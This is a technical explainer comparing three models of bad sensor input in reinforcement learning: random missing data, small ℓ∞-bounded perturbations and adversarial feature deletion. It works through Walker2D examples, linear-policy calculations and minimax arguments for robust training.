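# Adversarial missingness, ℓ∞-bounded perturbations and incomplete data in reinforcement learning

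## Policies, observations and the three ways of modelling a bad input

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps measurements to actions. The measurements are usually complete and exact in a simulator, but on a real machine cables come loose, gauges drift, and people occasionally tamper with signals. Researchers model such faults in three ways, which developed mostly separately. In work on incomplete data, readings usually go missing by chance. In work on ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, every reading can be slightly wrong, in whatever combination does the most harm. Adversarial missingness, the most recent of the three, removes a few readings entirely, choosing those whose loss does the most harm.

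### A walking robot as a decision process

*Walker2D*, a standard test task in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, simulates a robot with a torso and two legs. Every 8 milliseconds the policy receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities for the torso and joints. It outputs six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The run stops early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

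The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) adds the condition that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property. Joint angles alone would not satisfy this condition, because a thigh at a given angle may be swinging forwards or backwards, and what happens next depends on which. The robot's list satisfies it because it also includes the velocities.

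The state is the true condition of the robot. The observation is the vector of d numbers, called features, that the policy receives. Here d is 17, and each feature is one sensor reading. The observation matches the state when every sensor works, and the problems discussed below arise when the two differ.

Formally, a policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards still to come, often with later rewards counted for less:

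Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value function v(s) is a policy's expected return from state s onwards. It satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

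A bad reading reduces the robot's reward far more by making it fall than by making it waste effort. A walker that keeps up 3 metres per second earns just under 4 per step, or nearly 4,000 over a full undiscounted episode. If a bad reading makes it fall after 100 steps, it ends with about 400. The torque penalty for wasted effort can never exceed 0.006 per step.

### When the readings do not settle the state

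Without one knee angle, the other 16 numbers no longer determine the walker's posture. The task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the policy has to act on evidence about the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use a small example to show why memory helps. A robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, and its sensor reports only whether it is on the goal, which is square 3. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that cannot move stays put. At the start, squares 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely. The robot moves east and does not find the goal. The probabilities for the four squares are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, because a robot that started in square 2 would probably have reached the goal. If a second move east also misses the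 goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and if the robot computes it correctly, remembering more of its history would not improve its estimate of where it is. Similarly, the walker's angles and velocities over the last few steps narrow down what the missing knee angle must be.

### How to measure a change

Limiting changes to an observation requires a measure of their size. Suppose four readings change by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

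| Measure | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of readings that changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

An ℓ∞ limit lets every reading change by a small amount, while an ℓ0 limit caps how many readings can change but not the size of each change. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, although it is often called one, because doubling a vector does not double its number of nonzero entries.

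The choice matters in practice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play Atari games from four stacked screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each number by at most 0.001 (an ℓ∞ limit) cut the score by half or more, even though the altered images became identical to the originals once rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour. The researchers also tested an equivalent ℓ1 limit, which caps the total change but lets the attacker distribute it freely. That total works out to about 28 (0.001 × 28,224), enough to turn some 28 pixels from black to white. Concentrating the changes in this way lowered the scores even further.

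### Terms for missing readings

A threat model defines which changes to the input are possible, how many and how large they can be, and who or what chooses them. For missing readings, it centers on the mask, which is the set of absent features. A neural network cannot take a blank as input, so the designer puts a fill value in each gap, often zero or the feature's average.

Filling in a missing feature with zero can mislead the policy, because zero may also be a meaningful reading. In the walker's starting pose every joint angle is close to zero, so a zero in the knee's slot looks like a normal reading from a straight leg. A zero in the height slot would mean that the robot had already fallen. The usual remedy is a mask indicator, an extra vector with a 1 for each missing feature and a 0 for each present one (some papers use the opposite convention). The designer may also try imputation,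 which estimates the missing value from the features that are present and perhaps from earlier steps.

How much we can trust an estimate of a missing value depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976, which van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains with the example of a weighing scale.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** The scale's batteries run out. The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the weights.
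- **Missing at random (MAR).** The scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and somebody has recorded the surface each time. Among weighings on the same surface, the gaps are pure chance.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** The scale fails more often under heavier objects, so the chance of a gap depends on the very number that is absent.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, since the missing data can follow a strong pattern as long as that pattern depends only on things the analyst can see.

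*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies the three definitions to sequential decisions. In its model, each feature is either observed exactly or missing, with probabilities that may depend on the state. In one of its MNAR examples, a feature has two possible values, x and y, and is missing 50% of the time at x and 90% of the time at y. If x and y were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 64%, that a missing value is y. Under MCAR, the probability would have stayed at 50%. A policy that replaces every missing value with an average discards this information.

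### Three accounts of a bad input

Research on incomplete data usually assumes no adversary. A process whose probabilities may be unknown determines which readings are lost, and the designer wants a good average return under that process. The readings that arrive are correct. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, point out that missing values cause two problems when an agent learns while it acts. The best action may depend on the missing value, and the learning rule needs both the state the agent left and the state it reached. A poor guess also does lasting damage, because it influences the next action and therefore the data collected afterwards.

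With ℓ∞-bounded perturbations, the agent receives every reading, but each may be off by up to a small amount ε, with no flag to mark the error. The model assumes the most harmful combination of errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The adversary alters only what the policy receives, and the environment still evolves from the true state. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The adversary can also stand for the worst case of ordinary measurement error. They argue that a POMDP cannot express this setting because it draws observations from set probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Small errors also build up, unlike when a program labels separate photographs.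 *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that their effects compound along a trajectory. For example, a slightly wrong torque leaves a walker in a slightly worse posture, and the next error starts from there.

Adversarial missingness combines the missing features of the first approach with the adversary of the second. The adversary can remove up to k features, and it picks those whose absence lowers the return the most. The remaining features stay correct. *ADMISSABLE* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for reinforcement learning in which the adversary chooses its mask once and keeps it for the whole episode, as if the sensors had broken. The policy receives zeros in place of the missing features, together with the mask indicator, so the walker's 17 inputs become 34. The input therefore shows which readings are missing, whereas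 under an ℓ∞ attack it doesn't show which readings have been altered.

### Where the ideas came from

The worst-case view of missing inputs predates the term "adversarial missingness". In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) set up a game between the builder of a classifier and an opponent who deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. Their examples were dead camera pixels and words that disappear from spam as fashions change. They argued that random deletion may be the wrong model of how features disappear, and that a designer who plans for the worst case doesn't have to guess the right one. In a toy test with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest, a standard classifier's error rose as that feature went missing more often, while their classifier's error stayed roughly level. They also described a milder game in which the same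 features are missing from every input, much like a sensor that fails permanently.

Reinforcement learning researchers began studying tampered inputs and lost inputs separately in 2017. In February, Huang and colleagues published the first study of adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes, against trained policies. In May, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) introduced Sensor Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen sensors during training so that a driving policy learns to cope without them. Research on tampering grew much faster. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most extensively studied attacks in the field.

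*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "adversarial missingness" for attacks on causal structure learning, which infers from data which variables cause which. The paper assumes that sensors sign their records cryptographically, so an attacker cannot forge or alter a record but can still withhold parts of it. Well-chosen omissions lead the analyst to false conclusions about causes. That attack targets training data, whereas Stahlhofen and colleagues applied the term in September 2026 to the readings a policy receives while it acts. Their problem looks closer to the 2006 deletion game, which they do not cite, than to the one in *Deception by Omission*.

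They also ask whether a robot is more likely to meet an attacker who shifts all its sensor values by a tiny amount or one who disables a few sensors and tries to pick the important ones, and they call the answer debatable. The ℓ∞ limit came from image recognition, where it was meant to keep changes too small for a person looking at the picture to notice. People don't inspect readings from 17 joint sensors the way they look at a photograph, so a missing reading can go unnoticed too. For many machines, wear is the most likely cause of bad inputs. A frayed cable to the walker's knee is better modelled as missing values, while joint sensors that drift slightly with temperature are better modelled as small errors everywhere. Before choosing a training method, the engineer has to decide which of the three models fits the failure expected in deployment, and whether chance or an attacker will determine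 where it occurs.

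## The inputs each threat model allows, and the damage they can do

An adversary that shifts readings can produce different false observations from one that removes them. If we define the set of false observations each can produce, we can calculate how much harm each can do, at least to a simple policy, and check whether protection against one also protects against the other.

### The state-adversarial MDP

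Zhang and colleagues build the SA-MDP by adding one item to an ordinary MDP, a perturbation set B(s). For each true state s, this set contains every observation that the adversary may substitute. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them, ν(s). The policy's action probabilities become π(a|ν(s)), while the true state stays s. In the ℓ∞ version, the set is a box centred on the true state:

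B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i}

In their robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues normalise the readings and then set ε to 0.05 for the walker, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.2 for the four-legged Ant. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses the same ℓ∞ box, and its examples include an attacker who alters signals between the sensor and the policy.

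This is an adaptive adversary, meaning one that sees the true state and may choose anew at every step. It tries to make the policy's expected return as low as possible, and that lowest value is the worst-case return. For a given policy π, it satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

At each state, the adversary looks for the observation that leads to the worst combination of immediate and future reward. It may let the robot gain a little now if that makes it fall later. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the worst-case value. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, we can therefore compute how well a fixed policy performs against the strongest adversary.

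Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy at every state. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state counterexample for the SA-MDP. Their adversary makes each state look like another, so the policy that would be optimal without interference earns no reward, while a policy that picks actions at random still earns some. They also prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best at every state, because improving the worst case at one state can lower it at another.

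### Adversarial missingness

Stahlhofen and colleagues write the possible masks, for d features and at most k deletions, as the set

U = {u ⊂ {1, …, d} : |u| ≤ k}

and the masking function determines what the policy receives:

mᵤ(s)ᵢ = ⊥ if i is in u, and sᵢ otherwise

The symbol ⊥ stands for "missing". The value under a mask, vᵤ(s), is the expected return from state s when the policy receives mᵤ(s) at every step. It satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with π(a|mᵤ(s)) in place of π(a|s). The adversary minimises this value at the starting state s₀, and the designer looks for the policy with the best worst case:

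max over π of min over u in U of vᵤ(s₀)

The missingness adversary uses one mask for the whole episode, so the minimum is taken outside the Bellman equation. Its options are easy to list. If it can remove at most one feature, it has 18 possible masks for the walker, including the empty one. For Ant, which has 105 features in the version Stahlhofen and colleagues use, it has 106 masks at k = 1, 5,566 at k = 2 and 193,026 at k = 3. An ℓ∞ adversary has a continuous box of options at every state. The missingness objective concerns a single starting state, so it avoids the conflict between states that can leave an SA-MDP without a best policy.

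The SA-MDP can also model deletion if B(s) is the set of masked versions of s instead of a box. Its adversary could then remove the knee angle at one step and the torso height at the next. An adaptive deletion adversary can do at least as much harm as a fixed one, because it can choose to keep the same mask throughout. This follows from the two definitions, although it appears in neither paper.

### A deletion is a large change to a few readings

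The distance between ⊥ and the true reading is undefined because ⊥ is not a number. Once the designer replaces ⊥ with a fill value cᵢ, the deletion becomes an ordinary perturbation that changes feature i by |sᵢ − cᵢ| and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the walker's knee is at −0.6 radians and the fill value is zero, that feature changes by 0.6 radians. The perturbation is sparse because it changes at most k features, but the threat model does not limit the size of each change.

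Stahlhofen and colleagues argue that attacks bounded in ℓ∞, or in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, cannot represent an adversary who can only remove features. This is right when the bound is small. A large enough ℓ∞ box contains every deletion, but it also contains many other perturbations, as the worked example below shows.

A limit on the number of changed features comes closer to describing deletion. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) lets an adversary change up to a fixed number of features to any values. This includes every deletion of the same number of features, whatever the fill value. It is also much more dangerous than deletion, because the adversary can insert a false reading and hide that anything has changed, whereas a deletion can only produce the fill value. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010)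 similarly distinguishes classifiers that withstand small displacements from those that withstand deletions. It associates displacement with ordinary distance and deletion with Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists differ.

### What a linear policy loses

The simplest policy multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results, giving the output w·s = w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d. Suppose that harm means lowering this output. The ℓ∞ adversary can move each reading by ε in whichever direction reduces the sum, so reading i contributes a drop of ε|wᵢ|. The largest total drop is

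ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation to explain why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. With d inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmd, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%.

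Deleting reading i lowers the output by wᵢ(sᵢ − cᵢ), the reading's contribution minus that of its fill value. The adversary therefore deletes the k readings with the largest differences, except any whose deletion would raise the output.

Take five readings, all equal to 1, a fill value of zero, and two policies that both output 4:

| | Weights (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
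|---|---|---|
| Largest drop at ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest drop from one deletion | 2 | 0.8 |
| Largest drop from two deletions | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| ε that does as much damage as one deletion | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ε whose box contains every deletion | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ test gives the same result for both policies, but the worst single deletion cuts the first policy's output by half and the second's by a fifth. Raising ε enough to cover deletions also lets the ℓ∞ adversary do more damage than any single deletion. A deletion moves a reading by 1, so it lies outside the box at ε = 0.5, even though the adversary can already damage the first policy as much as the worst deletion does. At ε = 1, the box contains the deletion, but the adversary can also lower all five readings to zero at once and erase the whole output of 4. Training a policy against that adversary to survive the loss of one sensor would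 therefore mean preparing it to lose all five.

An ℓ∞ adversary can also do more damage than one that deletes readings. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 100 readings, each of size at most 0.5 with a weight of 1 or −1, and deleted readings are replaced with zero. At ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ adversary can lower the output by 10, whereas one deletion can lower it by at most 0.5, so the deleting adversary needs at least 20 deletions to do the same damage. The ℓ∞ attack is so strong because all its changes push the output in the same direction. If each reading moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the errors would mostly cancel, and the output would typically move by about 1.

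At ordinary budgets, neither the box nor the set of masked inputs contains the other. The box contains every deletion only if ε is at least as large as the biggest gap between a reading and its fill value. The masks never produce the whole box, however large k is, because each mask either moves a reading to its fill value or leaves it unchanged. A guarantee against small changes therefore doesn't cover deletions without a separate proof, and vice versa.

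### One mask per example, or one for all

Globerson and Roweis put the rule about the largest contributions at the centre of their 2006 deletion game. Their classifier reads a list of features x and assigns a label y, which is +1 or −1, according to the sign of w·x. They train it with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which penalises wrong answers and also right answers given by too narrow a margin. If an opponent sets K features to zero, the worst-case loss for one example becomes

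max(0, 1 − y w·x + t)

where t is the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ. In the first policy above, with y = 1 and K = 2, t is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Their formula requires exactly K deletions, so the opponent must use its whole budget even when a deletion would help the classifier. Stahlhofen and colleagues allow fewer.

Training would normally require a search over masks inside the search over weights. Globerson and Roweis avoid this by rewriting t as the smallest possible value of Kz + Σvⱼ, where no vⱼ is negative and z + vⱼ is at least y wⱼxⱼ for every feature j. At the minimum, z is a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. With z = 0.5 and v₁ = 1.5, the example again gives 2 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5. Both searches are now minimisations, so a standard solver can solve them together.

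That version lets the opponent choose a separate mask for each example. Their milder game, with one mask for all examples, is harder to compute. With separate masks, the opponent sorts the contributions within each example, but with a common mask the opponent has to balance the effects across all examples, and the only method they offer is to try every combination. They often needed K to be around 10, which would mean about 43 billion masks for their 57-term spam data.

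In reinforcement learning, the order of difficulty reverses when k is small, and a fixed adversary is easier to evaluate than an adaptive one. A fixed adversary has only 17 single-sensor masks to choose from for the walker, so we can estimate the damage by running some episodes under each. An adaptive adversary cannot just sort the contributions at each step, because what it removes now affects which state the robot reaches next.

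Globerson and Roweis found that a classifier trained for worst-case deletions also helped when features were deleted at random. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms, it made fewer errors than a standard classifier until about 20 terms were missing, after which both did no better than always guessing the more common class. When 50 random pixels were deleted from images of handwritten fours and sevens, the best setting for telling them apart was K = 25. A worst-case deletion does more harm than a random one, so the best K for random deletions can be well below the number of features deleted.

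### Spreading the weight over many readings

The two policies in the table differ only in how evenly they spread their weight. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) explains why training often produces uneven weights. Designers usually penalize large weights to avoid overfitting. A penalty on the sum of squares still lets training put a large weight on one feature and small weights on the others. A penalty on the sum of absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, which gives a sparse classifier. In the paper's extreme example, one feature equals the correct answer throughout the training data, so the algorithm puts most of its weight on that feature. If that feature is then missing, the classifier has very little information left to use.

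Dekel and colleagues therefore limit the largest weight, requiring ‖w‖∞ ≤ C. If readings lie between −1 and 1 and the fill value is zero, each deletion can change the classifier's score by at most C, and k deletions by at most kC. The classifier must then draw on many features to reach a confident answer. Dekel and colleagues report better results than Globerson and Roweis, whose penalty on the sum of squares still lets one weight grow large. However, the approach needs redundancy, because limiting a sensor's weight can't replace its information if no other sensor carries it.

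Features can also differ in importance. Each feature has a weight, and the adversary may remove any group whose total weight stays within a budget. For a walker, a designer might give the torso height a weight of 3 and each joint velocity a weight of 1. With a budget of 3, the adversary could remove either the torso height alone or up to three joint velocities.

Dekel and colleagues extend the deletion guarantee to features that are replaced by random noise, as when a contaminated blood sample spoils some of a patient's test results. The adversary chooses which features are replaced but not the noise values, which average zero and stay between −1 and 1, so much of the noise cancels out. With weights of at most 1, noise in 20 features has at most a 1% chance of lowering the output by more than 13.6. For 2,000 features, the corresponding drop is about 136, whereas an adversary who could also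 choose the values could lower the output by 2,000.

Small changes to every input require a different penalty. The ℓ∞ adversary's damage is ε‖w‖₁, so the natural defence is to keep the sum of the absolute weights low. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves a general version of this link for a common type of linear classifier. It shows that penalising a norm of the weights is equivalent to preparing for worst-case disturbances measured in the dual norm, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) conclude that designers should penalise the largest weight if the attacker changes a few features, and the sum if the attacker changes every feature slightly. In their tests on spam and malicious PDF files, where the attacker changed a few words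 or keywords, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. By contrast, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) finds that sparsity strengthens guarantees against small changes to all inputs.

Concentrating a policy's weights on one reading can reduce the damage from perturbations but increase the damage from missing data. For example, let the readings be (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), again with a fill value of zero. A concentrated policy with weights (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an even policy with five weights of ⅔ both output 4. A perturbation with ε = 0.1 can lower the concentrated policy's output by 0.2 and the even policy's by 0.33. If the first reading is missing, the concentrated policy's output drops by 4 and the even policy's by 1.33.

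Demontis and colleagues measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weight with E = ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), which runs from 1/d, when only one weight is nonzero, to 1, when all weights are equally large. E also gives a rough test of which adversary does more damage to a linear policy, though they do not use it that way. Let r be the distance from the most heavily weighted reading to its fill value. Deleting that reading moves the output by r‖w‖∞, and the ℓ∞ adversary moves it by εdE‖w‖∞, so the deletion does more damage when r is greater than εdE. For the walker, εd is 0.05 × 17 = 0.85. If the fill value is the reading's average and the reading is two standard deviations from it, the deletion does more than twice as much damage as the ℓ∞ adversary, even when all weights are equally large. For Ant, which has 111 features in the version Zhang and colleagues use, εd is 22.2. With equally large weights,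 the ℓ∞ adversary does about 11 times as much damage as the same deletion.

### Units and fill values

The effect of an ℓ∞ attack with a given ε depends on the units of the readings. If a linear policy gives the torso height a weight of 2 per metre, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can change the output by up to 0.2 through this reading. If the height is in millimetres, the equivalent weight is 0.002, and the same ε changes the output by at most 0.0002. Deleting a height of 1.2 metres and filling in zero changes the output by 2.4 in either unit. A single ε for metres, radians and radians per second means little until the readings share a common scale, which is why Zhang and colleagues normalise them first. Even then, ε = 0.05 means a twentieth of each reading's usual spread, which may not match the sensor's accuracy.

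For deletion, the fill value matters more. In the table, the first policy's output fell by 2 when its main reading of 1 was replaced with 0. The output would fall by 1 with a fill value of 0.5, and would not change at that moment with a fill value of 1. With a fill value of −1, it would fall by 4, which is the whole output.

Scaling can unintentionally change the physical value that a zero fill represents. In raw units, replacing a torso height of 1.2 metres with zero is a large change. After normalisation, zero is the average height, and a robot walking steadily may never be far from it. Deletion can still do harm when the fill value is the average. If a knee swings regularly about its average angle, a linear policy's errors cancel over a full stride, but the policy no longer responds to the knee. A mask indicator lets a linear policy learn its own fill value, because the weight on each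 flag can add any constant when the reading is missing.

### Policies that are not linear

For very small input changes, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replace w with the gradient, which measures how strongly a score responds to each input near its current value, and move every input by ε in the harmful direction. A deletion may change a reading too much for this approximation to hold, because the slope near a knee angle of −0.6 can be a poor guide to what the network does at zero. Running the policy on the masked input gives the actual change in its action, and this takes little computation when there are few masks.

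Zhang and colleagues bound the return lost through changed actions by a constant times the largest change that any allowed observation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. This distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The bound holds for any perturbation set, so it covers deletions as well as boxes, but it is very loose. At γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest possible reward. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities change by less than about 0.5%. It is mainly useful as a justification for training a policy to act similarly on similar observations. In their experiments, a standard walker policy earned about 4,620 per episode. Random errors within ε = 0.05 reduced that to 4,480, and the strongest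 attack reduced it to 914.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that protection against small changes does not carry over to sparse ones. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tests classifiers of small photographs against an attacker who may change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour. Four classifiers trained against small ℓ∞ changes were correct on 85% to 92% of untouched images, but on only 5% to 7% under this attack. A classifier trained against sparse changes was still correct on 62% under the attack. The attacker chooses the new colours, so these figures probably overstate the damage from deleting 20 pixels.

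Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that sometimes no classifier can withstand both ℓ∞ and sparse attacks. In their task, one strong feature usually equals the correct label, +1 or −1, and many weak features lean slightly towards it. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features averages 0.2 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features then has the right sign about 98% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.4 can reverse the average of every weak feature but cannot change the sign of the strong one. A sparse adversary with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but barely affect the sum. Tramèr and Boneh show that, averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the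 same answer.

That result depends on the sparse adversary being able to forge the strong feature. If it can only delete one feature and leave a zero, a simple rule copes with both attacks by following the strong feature unless it is exactly zero, and otherwise using the sum of the weak ones. This works because the strong feature is zero only when the adversary has deleted it. The paper does not calculate the rule's error rate, but its definitions imply 5% under the ℓ∞ attack and about 7% under the worst single deletion.

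## What the agent can know: absent values, wrong values and who moves first

The rule of following the strong feature unless it is exactly zero works because the agent can detect a deletion from the zero, but it has no such sign that a value was forged. Comparing threat models by the size of the changes they allow misses this difference.

Suppose the walker's knee reading is missing and the mask indicator flags it. The other 16 readings are correct, so the true state lies somewhere on a line along which only the knee angle varies. If instead every reading may be off by up to ε, the true state lies in a small box around the observation, and the agent cannot be sure of any of the 17 readings. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) point out in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that an agent under this kind of attack receives only the altered state and no information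 it can trust to be uncorrupted. The line may be much longer than the box is wide, but the agent knows that only the knee angle is uncertain, and it can switch to a way of walking that depends less on that angle.

### A best policy for every mask

Suppose the adversary picks its mask before the episode and the policy receives the mask indicator. Two different masks then never produce the same input, because their indicators differ, so we can treat the policy as a collection of sub-policies, one for each mask. Each episode uses only one of them. Changing how the robot walks without its knee reading has no effect on how it walks without its height reading.

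Let V*ᵤ be the highest expected return from the starting state s₀ that any sub-policy can reach under mask u. If we put the best sub-policy for every mask into one policy, that policy reaches V*ᵤ under each of them. No other policy can do better under any mask, so

max over π of min over u of vᵤ(s₀) = min over u of V*ᵤ = min over u of max over π of vᵤ(s₀)

On the left side, the designer commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the most damaging mask. The right side reverses the order, so the designer builds a policy for a mask the adversary has already committed to. Moving second is usually an advantage, so the left side is smaller in most games. Here the order makes no difference, because a single policy specifies the best response to every mask.

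The same reasoning applies to training with random masks. If training draws each mask u with nonzero probability p(u), the average return is the sum of p(u)vᵤ(s₀) over all masks. Each term depends on a different sub-policy, so the sum is highest only when every sub-policy is best for its mask. A policy that maximizes the average return therefore also maximizes the worst-case return, whatever the nonzero probabilities are. A policy that maximizes the worst-case return may not maximize the average, because improving it under the easier masks doesn't raise the worst-case return.

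This argument follows from Stahlhofen and colleagues' definitions, although their paper does not make it. If its conditions hold, the gap they measured between random and worst-case training must come from limited training or limited network capacity.

Statisticians have found the same structure in prediction with missing inputs. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) writes the best predictor as a set of functions, one for each pattern of missing values. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) does the same for logistic models, which predict yes-or-no outcomes. With d inputs there can be 2ᵈ patterns, or 131,072 for the walker's 17 readings.

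### How the argument can fail

The result holds only if the agent can see the mask, the adversary cannot change the mask during the episode, and the policy can represent a different response for each mask.

A robot at a junction with two beacons shows why the mask must be visible. The readings are (1, 0) if the exit is on the left and (0, 1) if it is on the right, and both are equally likely. The adversary can disable one beacon, whose reading is then replaced with zero. If a flag marks the missing reading, the robot can still find the exit from the other beacon. Without a flag, (0, 0) can mean that the exit is on the left and the first beacon is dead, or that the exit is on the right and the second beacon is dead. The robot can still turn correctly every time if the designer knows which beacon is dead when choosing the policy. If the designer has to commit first, the best guarantee is 75%,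 which the robot achieves by tossing a coin at (0, 0). Memory helps if the same beacon stays dead. Once the robot has received (1, 0) at an earlier junction, it can infer that the first beacon works, so (0, 0) must mean that the exit is on the right.

An adaptive adversary is a problem even when the policy receives a flag, because whether a value is missing can depend on the value itself. Suppose a reading is +1 or −1 and the correct action is to match it. The right response to a gap is +1 if the adversary deletes only readings of +1, and −1 if it deletes only readings of −1, so no policy can be best against both adversaries. This is the MNAR problem with an opponent setting the probabilities. An adaptive adversary can also switch masks between steps, so the return no longer depends on one sub-policy at a time. A fixed mask carries no information about the state if the adversary chooses it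 without knowing how the episode will start, or if there is only one starting state, as in the missingness objective.

The policy may also be too simple to use a different rule for each mask. Suppose two sensors both measure x, which is positive as often as negative, and the correct output is x. In a linear policy, the two weights must sum to 1 when both readings are present. If either reading is missing and filled with zero, the other's weight must be 1. No pair of weights meets both conditions. A mask indicator doesn't help, because in a linear policy it can only add a constant to the output.

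Random and worst-case training now give different results. If both readings are present 80% of the time and each one is missing 10% of the time, random training minimizes the average squared error by giving each reading a weight of about 0.53, which makes the output about 47% too small whenever a reading is missing. Worst-case training gives each reading a weight of ⅔, which makes the output a third too large with both readings and a third too small with one. A policy that can multiply readings by flags can give the exact answer in every case, so both kinds of training would ideally produce it.

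*Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020) gives an example in which a missing value changes the kind of function needed to predict the outcome. The outcome is the sum of two inputs plus noise, and the second input depends exponentially on the first. If the second is missing, the best prediction from the first input, x, is x + eˣ, which no linear model can represent.

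A neural network can represent such functions, but it has to use the same weights for all the masks. It also gets little training on each mask. If training deletes one of Ant's 105 sensors at random in each episode, each sensor is missing in about 1% of the episodes, including the sensor whose loss does the most damage.

### When an adversary can make states look alike

A missing knee reading also makes different states look alike, but if the mask is fixed and visible, the agent knows which states it cannot tell apart, and its task is an ordinary POMDP. Belaire and colleagues note that an SA-MDP also becomes a POMDP once we fix the adversary's rule for altering observations. However, the agent doesn't know that rule. In the ℓ∞ version, if no reading differs by more than 2ε between two states, the adversary can make them look identical by reporting the point halfway between them. The policy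 must then respond to both in the same way, even if the best actions in them are opposite.

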